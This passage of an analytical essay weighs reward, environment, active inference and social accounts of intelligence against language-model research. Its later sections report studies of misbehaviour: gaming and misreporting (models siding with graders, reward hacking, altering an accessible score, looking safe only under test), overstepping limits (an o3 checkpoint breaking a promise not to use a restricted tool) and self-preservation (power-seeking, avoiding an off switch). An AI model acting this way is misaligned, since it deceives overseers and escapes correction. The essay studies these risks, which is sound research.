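It's also uncertain whether evolution maximised anything. Hamidi and Deacon quote Simon's view that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice", or reach an acceptable standard without finding the best option. They add that some changes spread by chance and others persist because selection against them has weakened. A trait can therefore be common without having increased reproductive success.

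Experiments on living animals can answer narrower questions. Researchers could raise birds from the same parents in groups of different sizes, with the same food, and test them as adults. They could also breed fast-reproducing animals for many generations in simple and complicated surroundings. These experiments could show how much group size or surroundings contribute to a particular ability. Researchers couldn't vary the objective of natural selection, but they could vary what an individual animal finds rewarding and see which abilities it learns whatever the reward.

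## Evidence from language models

Animals learn from prediction and reward at the same time, but developers of language models usually separate the two. They first train a base model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This training lowers the model's average surprise.

Language models have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can test the same model before and after this training to see what the reward added.

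Language models offer some support for each of the four accounts. The first stage of training minimises surprise, and the second maximises reward. The training text is a very rich environment, although the base model can't act in it. Societies of people wrote that text, and developers now also run many models together as teams.

### What the reward account predicted

"Reward is enough" appeared a year after GPT-3. In it, Silver and colleagues expected a fixed collection of data to be enough for intelligence only on problems that the data already largely solves. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can look for gaps in its knowledge and try things that nobody in the data did.

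Silver and colleagues were similarly cautious about language. They accepted that predicting text had brought progress on grammar, meaning and summarising, which researchers used to study separately. But people also use language to get things done and have to find words for situations that no collection of text covers. A salesperson, for example, learns which words sell, and a new disease has to be described for the first time. Silver and colleagues concluded that predicting language may not produce these wider abilities.

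In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) concede that training on human data gave language models a "sweeping level of generality", while earlier RL agents, which mastered Go and StarCraft, never moved from closed simulations to open-ended problems. The most general AI systems of the time got most of their breadth from prediction, without pursuing a reward in a rich environment.

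A defender of the reward account can reply that the people who wrote the text were pursuing rewards of their own, which may explain why the text contains so much useful knowledge. But the model received none of those rewards, so they don't explain how it acquired that knowledge.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think that human data is running out and that the next advances will come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They expect these agents, unlike language models, to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act in the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, and to get their rewards from the effects of their actions. They think the agents may also learn to reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

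The third difference matters most for the reward account. Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. If an expert reads a cake recipe and gives it a high score, the model learns to write recipes that look good to experts. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded. They argue that without it, a model can't discover a better recipe if the expert doesn't recognise that it's better.

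The best example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. That is a thousand times as many as it was given, which shows how much an agent can produce for itself when it has a reliable check. But AlphaProof needed human proofs to start from, and mathematics is unusual in having such a check.

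Silver and Sutton also depart a little from the example of the pebble collector. They still think that one simple reward, pursued very effectively, might be enough for broad intelligence, but they see that such an agent would be hard to direct, so they suggest a reward that changes with what the user wants. If a user asks to get fitter, the agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust the combination. This design is sensible, but choosing the reward takes a good deal of human judgement.

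They wrote that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, but learning by prediction has since sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. The evaluation organisation METR used that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

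Neither author has since moved towards language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say rather than what would happen, and that it has no goal in the world. Their companies, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab, are both pursuing AI that learns from experience.

### Does RL add abilities or only make them reliable?

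If reward is the source of new abilities, a language model should be able to do things after RL that it couldn't do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is:

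pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

RL can make a model much more reliable while slightly reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. With one try per problem, its average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both at least once, so the average score falls from over 99% before RL to 50% after it.

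Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The RL-trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version. In a separate training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while success within 256 tries fell.

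Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were only guessing. When the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guesser has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On a test of school arithmetic, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems that the base model had solved. On a harder competition, they found one for five of six problems, but six is too few to prove much.

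"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models come from the base model and are limited by it. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions increased the number of problems it could solve. In that comparison, prediction added abilities that reward did not. However, the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself learned to reason partly through RL, so some of what the small model copied may have come from RL.

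The conclusion depends on what counts as already having an ability. A base model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of words, so in a sense it already "contains" every proof that anyone will ever write, as does a machine that types at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of tries. That reply is fair for problems with short solutions but weaker for problems with long ones. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 tries. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. RL has only made each step more reliable, but anyone who needs the task done would say that the model has gained an ability.

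*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can build complex reasoning absent from the base model by improving the simpler steps. Relying on many tries also has a practical problem, because someone who gets 256 different answers still has to find the right one.

### Why later studies disagree

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *ProRL*, suspected that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many tries it had. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong. This is good evidence against a strict limit on what reinforcement learning can add, although the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it wasn't a pure base model.

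Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give almost the opposite diagnosis, that models are trained too long on problems they can already solve. During RL, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, so it would be practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (a measure called pass@256). Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model favour one way of solving problems over others, some of which it may need elsewhere.

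Training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised average first-try success on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered average success within 256 tries from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the average didn't show the gains.

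They then designed a method that concentrates on problems with very few or no successes in eight attempts. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard RL method, by the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Base model | Standard RL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
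| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method avoids the losses and raises first-try success well above the base model's. The evidence that it adds abilities is weaker. It barely exceeds the base model on MATH-500 and MinervaMath and only matches it on OlympiadBench. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there is three problems. Still, the results show that the decline Yue and colleagues measured comes from how researchers usually apply RL and isn't an unavoidable effect of learning from reward.

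In all these studies, nobody knows exactly what text the base models were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic stories. The stories in the first stage needed between two and ten operations. The researchers then trained the models with RL on stories of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

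- On stories of up to ten operations, RL improved first-try success but not success within 128 tries, whatever it trained on. This is what Yue and colleagues had found.
- When RL used stories of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, success within 128 tries rose on those stories and on even longer ones. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.
- When the RL stories were much too hard, the gains disappeared.

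Zhang and colleagues also varied the setting of the stories, for instance from a zoo to a school. If examples from a setting made up none or only 0.1% of the base model's training data, RL couldn't teach the model to solve problems in that setting. If simple examples from the setting made up 1%, RL could teach the model to solve problems there with 20 operations.

This experiment does more than any other to reconcile the two sides. Training with reward gave the models a new ability, combining steps into longer solutions than they had ever seen, but only when the models had already learned the steps through prediction and sometimes succeeded by chance. The models were tiny and the stories artificial, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to large models.

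Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates these two conditions: whether a model can carry out each step separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of tries. In experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from RL because, as with the combination lock, they never happened to put the steps together. After the models had seen a modest number of worked combinations, RL brought large improvements.

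*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a formal version of this limit, in which no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. It treats the wider dispute as unresolved, which seems too pessimistic given the controlled experiments' consistent results on when RL adds something. It is still uncertain how often those conditions hold in the training of the largest models.

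Examining models' internal activity has not yet helped much in determining whether RL changes how they reason. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of RL training. At each stage, they planted arithmetic errors in its reasoning and trained a simple classifier to detect them from the network's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at every stage, so they concluded that RL had changed what the model wrote but not how it reasoned. However, this training had raised first-try success by only 3.3 percentage points, and the earliest stage they examined was 200 steps into RL. Because the model hardly improved, its unchanged response to planted errors is weak evidence about models that improved a lot.

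### When random rewards work

In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward doesn't always have to be correct to improve a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a standard benchmark of 500 math problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.1, and random rewards by 21.4.

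A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm tends to strengthen whatever a model already does often. This model often worked through problems by writing code, which worked well for it, and training made it do so more often. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

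Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a less flattering explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, so it had very probably seen many of the questions in training. It couldn't complete any questions from a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have read. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, but random rewards didn't.

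Some of the gains from brief RL may also come from how models present their answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, base models scored better on every benchmark. So a model that learns only to put its answer in the expected place will appear to have improved at mathematics.

These findings make many early results hard to interpret, including some from the dispute over pass@k, which relied heavily on Qwen models. They don't show that reward is useless, because only correct rewards worked on the fresh problems. A convincing experiment now needs previously unpublished problems and a control group of models trained with random rewards.

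### Entropy without answers

In another 2025 paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues trained models to be more certain of their outputs, without rewarding correct answers. In one version, the only reward was for low entropy in the model's choice of words. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained this way did about as well as, or better than, models trained with standard RL methods on 60,000 problems with known answers.

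Training a model to reduce the entropy of its answers works if its most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. Training that removes this entropy will probably make the model give the more common answer, which is the right one, every time. If the percentages were reversed, the same training would probably make it wrong every time. The method draws out what the base model has already learned, but it can't correct errors in what was learned.

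Entropy also falls when models learn from correct rewards. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula described the relation between a model's performance R and the entropy H of its outputs:

R = −a eᴴ + b

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, performance is 0.30 when the entropy is 0.7 and 0.48 when it is 0.1. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above 0.5, because the model no longer tries anything new that reward could strengthen. Cui and colleagues therefore looked for ways to keep the entropy from falling so quickly.

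When given many tries, RL-trained models solve fewer problems than their base models, and the reduced variety of their outputs explains only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues made an RL-trained model's outputs as random as those of its base model, and it still solved fewer problems.

The entropy that Agarwal and Cui measured is a model's uncertainty about its own next word, while the entropy in Friston's theory is that of the states a living thing occupies and the observations it receives from the world. A model can be certain of what it will write yet constantly surprised by the replies, and an animal can keep its temperature steady by varying its movements a great deal. The success of entropy minimisation in language models is therefore not evidence for active inference. The first stage of training is closer to Friston's principle because it reduces the surprise of incoming text, but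 the base model can't act to change what it reads.

### Societies of thought

RL changes how models reason as well as how often they are right. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason better because they simulate a conversation between several points of view. Its co-authors include Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who later argued that intelligence is inherently social.

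Kim and colleagues collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models and several ordinary ones. They used another language model to identify four behaviours in each text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. For the same problem and text length, question-and-answer exchanges were 34 percentage points more likely to appear in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training, and shifts in perspective were 21 points more likely. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

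To test whether conversation helps, the researchers intervened in a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", about two-thirds of the time in conversation. The task was a number puzzle, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

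That is a large effect from a small change, which makes it hard to dismiss conversation as mere style. But strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. A person working alone can also say "wait, that's wrong" and try again. The experiment shows that reacting to one's own work helps on this puzzle, but it's less clear that the reaction has to be social. Evans and colleagues go further in their essay, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models. Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the texts represent a simulated group or a single mind imagining one.

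The experiment most relevant to the reward account used RL to train a base model with 3 billion parameters. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. Conversation was not rewarded. Over 250 steps, accuracy on a number puzzle rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common as accuracy rose. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them.

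This result fits the reward account, although a supporter of the social account could reply that the reward produced a kind of conversation. The base model had also been trained to predict text containing an enormous number of human arguments before it received any reward, so RL may have found an existing pattern rather than created one. Researchers could test this by removing all dialogue from a base model's training text and seeing whether reward still led to debate.

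Kim and colleagues showed that training models on dialogues before RL helps. They first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems, with the same correct answers. After 40 steps of RL, the Qwen models trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, and those trained on monologues reached 28%. With a Llama model, the accuracies after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The Qwen model that skipped this initial training eventually caught up, so for Qwen, dialogue mainly made learning faster.

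### Teams at equal cost

The voices in one model's reasoning share a network and a reward, so they aren't separate agents like those in hide-and-seek, where each side learned to beat the other. Developers also run several copies of a model as a team, exchanging messages as they work on a task. Such teams often do better than one agent, but they also use far more computing power.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team with one leader and several assistants did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research tasks. Such teams also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. On a related test of finding information online, the amount of text alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from using more text.

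*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team while keeping the tools and the amount of text the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked independently and never checked one another also multiplied errors.

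These results fit the cautious expectation of Genewein and colleagues that present teams would gain mainly from working in parallel. Ten agents can read ten reports at the same time, but dividing a plan with ten steps in a fixed order among them adds messages and misunderstandings without saving any steps. The comparison doesn't test the stronger claim that agents become more intelligent by interacting, because the models in these teams didn't learn from one another. Testing that would require training some models together and others alone, as Leibo and colleagues did with their clams.

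### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems, whose solutions could not have been in their training data. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, the total was 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

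The team may not deserve the credit for those results, because the next set came about quite differently. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

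A large team of agents was therefore not necessary for new mathematics in general, though it may have been for Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, because the public accounts don't include a comparison with one agent working alone on the problem for as long as the whole team did. A single prompt doesn't reveal much about the process either, since the model may have reasoned at great length, or in many parallel attempts, before it wrote anything down.

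These results settle an older question by showing that systems that start from human text can go well beyond what people have written. Silver and colleagues doubted that imitation alone could do this, and the new proofs don't contradict them, since the leading models are also trained with a great deal of RL. Mathematics is the kind of subject in which Silver and Sutton expected learning from experience to work, because a computer can check a formal proof and supply a grounded reward. Reward is therefore a plausible explanation for the proofs, but this hasn't been demonstrated yet. Base models were also improving much faster in 2026, and better prediction may have put the proofs within reach of RL.

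In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The total number of operations doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each kind of training. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the base model, the model after RL and teams of each on the same problems with the same computing power. It would also need a model trained with random rewards.

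Even those experiments might not show how much each ingredient contributed. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, RL achieved almost nothing in a setting absent from the base model's training, but up to 60 percentage points more when 1% of that training came from the setting. Neither the small amount of prediction nor the reward had much effect without the other, so it would be misleading to credit all 60 points to either one. If the proofs of 2026 depended on prediction, reward and teamwork in the same way, there is no correct percentage to assign to each.

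## What each account implies for advanced AI agents

The four accounts also suggest different ways to shape what a powerful AI agent will try to do. A designer who thinks reward explains intelligence will work mainly on the reward, while one who thinks the environment explains it will work on the training tasks. A designer who prefers active inference will specify the agent's preferences, and one who thinks intelligence is social will design rules for groups of agents.

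### The kitchen robot

Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. This single goal requires perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory to recall where they belong, language to predict from conversation when somebody is about to make a mess, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess.

Glukhov replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot might instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, because a kitchen without them stays clean. The designer has to add constraints to prevent this, and a more capable robot needs more of them. If the family gets a parakeet, the designer has to recheck them all. Glukhov thinks it is absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

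A reward can produce the expected abilities and terrible behaviour at the same time. A robot that could get rid of a family without anyone stopping it would need perception, planning and social intelligence at least as much as one that tidied up after them, so the example doesn't refute the claim about abilities.

The robot's best plan also depends on where its reward comes from. If a sensor measures cleanliness, an empty house may give the highest reward. If the reward comes from a person who looks in and approves, a robot that removed everybody would get no more reward. It might do better to keep one person to inspect the house and control what that person sees.

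Glukhov's point about trial and error is weaker now that developers start from language models, which learn from text that killing is wrong before they receive any reward. However, a robot that has learned a rule may still break it if doing so brings more reward. Whether it does depends on the goals it acquired in training.

### Being trained by reward and wanting reward

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained by reward does not necessarily want reward. During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent. If a robot is rewarded for picking up a dirty plate, the algorithm strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action. The robot may end up pursuing clean plates or tidy shelves without considering the reward.

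Suppose the robot could get the maximum reward by pressing a hidden button on its back. If it never presses the button in training, training never reinforces pressing it. If the robot later learns about the button, it may avoid it, because pressing it could change the robot into one that no longer cares about plates. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, but the training never distinguished the two goals.

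Turner's argument shows that training an agent with reward doesn't automatically make it want reward, but an agent could still come to want it. A language model trained on text about RL can infer that a program is probably scoring its answers. If trying to score well earns more reward, training can strengthen that habit like any other.

### Do models side with their grader?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or person that scores the model's answers. A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

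They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed this. If each copy writes in the style that its own grader supposedly rewards, the model is putting the grader's reward ahead of users' preferences.

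The documents had to put what users liked in conflict with what the grader rewarded. Otherwise, a model that learned that the grader rewarded comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and write them to help users. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

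They then applied it to several stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In some versions of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in others the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task.

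| Stage of RL | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the largest change was towards honesty, when the model believed that honesty would be rewarded. The model might stop being honest if it thought nobody was grading it, so this change is only limited reassurance.

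vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, a model whose developers published versions from before and after RL. The effect didn't appear. RL with verifiable rewards therefore doesn't always make a model side with its grader, though it's unclear whether the difference comes from the amount of RL, the tasks or the models themselves.

The shorter account of the original work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader. But the two often occur together. Training one open model to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, which had learned to hack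 less thoroughly, changed far less.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which suggests that representing the grader had helped it score well.

If reward-seeking arises, developers may find it hard to train away. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward receives full reward, so training doesn't push it to change.

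### How unrewarded traits spread

A habit can spread during RL even if the reward function doesn't refer to it. Biologists describe a similar process with an equation that George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average over one generation equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In RL, a model's attempts at a problem correspond to animals, and reward corresponds to offspring.

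Suppose a model starts 40% of its attempts by considering what the grader will check. These attempts receive an average reward of 0.7 and the rest average 0.5, so the overall average is 0.58. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that start this way would rise to 0.4 × 0.7/0.58, or about 48%. This would happen even if considering the grader didn't cause the higher rewards and only tended to occur alongside something that did.

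*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and those that tended to accompany low quality became rarer. A trait that no attempt displayed couldn't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical use of this idea. The developers used how common a behaviour was before RL, and the scores of attempts that included it, to predict how it would change during RL. They also predicted gains in reward and compared these predictions with the results of 318 training runs. They then filtered data and adjusted rewards to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

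Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait and not only its symptoms. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several RL pipelines.

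Developers can miss such habits if they look only at scores. In four controlled environments, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence, or to alter a score they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. Some of these shortcuts also spread through further training.

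### Changing the reward

The vector rewards that Vamplew and colleagues favour would score harm to people separately. A designer could then set a limit on harm that no amount of cleanliness could outweigh. Somebody would still have to define harm, and Glukhov's robot could exploit anything the definition left out. But checking a separate score for harm is easier than working out how much harm is hidden in a total.

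Byrnes suggested using separate reward signals for planning and speaking. In a system with only one reward, a false statement that helps a plan succeed earns reward along with the plan. If the part that speaks learns from a different signal, which rewards accurate descriptions of the system's plans, a successful lie no longer strengthens lying. However, rewarding accuracy requires knowing what the system was planning. The planning part might also learn to make plans that sound harmless when described.

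Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that some rewards will remain flawed. It proposes steering models towards a harmless form of reward-seeking, as a dam's spillway carries floodwater down a chosen route. This could be safer than leaving the outcome to chance, but it deliberately encourages a motive that other developers are trying to remove.

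Developers can also influence which motives appear in the first place. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reward can evaluate only what the model tries. If a model never acts out of concern for the user, reward can't strengthen that concern.

Another approach is to reward good behaviour directly and hope that it generalises. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to study whether the benefits carry over to situations outside the training. Good scores on alignment tests wouldn't be enough to show this, because a reward-seeker that recognised the tests would also do well. Researchers could learn more by giving these models invented documents in which the grader rewards dishonesty and checking whether the models stay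 truthful.

### Varied training and general motives

If the environment accounts for most of an agent's abilities, as Simon's example of the ant on the beach suggests, designers should put their effort into the training tasks. DeepMind did this when it trained agents on 700,000 games in XLand. But training on such varied tasks may give agents general motives that nobody wanted as well as general abilities.

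Apollo Research's framework predicts that, with computing power fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. In a single environment, the model can practise a trick specific to that environment 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly across 1,000 environments, it can practise each such trick only ten times, but on every attempt it can still practise working out what the grader rewards.

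*Physics of RL* explored the same idea in an earlier mathematical model. The model divided attempts into those that reasoned about reward and those that didn't, and allowed each kind to improve with practice. Practice in one environment also helped in similar ones. Even if reward-seeking was rare at first, it could take over if there were enough environments. The rarer it was at first, the more environments this took, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

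The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that this skill carries over between environments at least as well as the specific tricks do. In the model, getting better at a task in the ordinary way also doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task, which is unrealistic. The model is meant as a source of hypotheses to test on real AI models.

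Other things besides reward-seeking also work in many environments. A commenter on the model gave arithmetic as an example. If graders are accurate, wanting to give users what they need should also earn reward almost everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally. Varied training may therefore favour general motives without determining which one a model acquires.

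An agent's goal may depend partly on what stands out in its environment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced which goals the agents carried over. The agent that ran past its coin fits this pattern if the direction was easier to notice than the coin.

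Training environments can also differ from real ones in what they reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a test environment, which always rewards finishing the task, with one in which people sometimes reward something else. It uses an evolutionary model in which all copies of an agent face the same situation at once, and copies that take the wrong action disappear.

Suppose people reward finishing in 70% of cases and stopping in 30%, and the agent can't tell which case it is in. If all the copies always finish, the first case that calls for stopping eliminates every one of them. If a share f of copies finish, the population's average growth depends on:

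0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.7, so the most successful line of agents stops 30% of the time. When the environment always rewards finishing, the best value of f is 1, and an agent developed in that environment will do badly among people.

This is a useful warning, but the exact percentages depend on the harsh rule that a wrong action eliminates a copy. Ordinary RL maximises average reward, so it would favour finishing every time if both correct actions earned the same reward. An agent that learned to tell the two cases apart would do better than either policy.

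### Why many goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) is also about environments, and proves that in many of them, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open. The proof is about optimal behavior rather than the behavior that training produces.

Suppose a robot can either let somebody switch it off permanently or stay on and move permanently to the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Each of these four outcomes has a different reward per step, and the robot maximizes its long-run reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the outcomes. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the robot gets more reward by avoiding the switch. If staying on gave it access to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would get more reward by avoiding the switch in 99% of the possible assignments.

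The robot avoids the off switch because the environment offers more outcomes if it stays on. It can do this without fearing being off or valuing its own survival. Turner and colleagues use "power" in roughly this sense, to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The pebble collector that founds a corporation is a more ambitious example of gaining such power.

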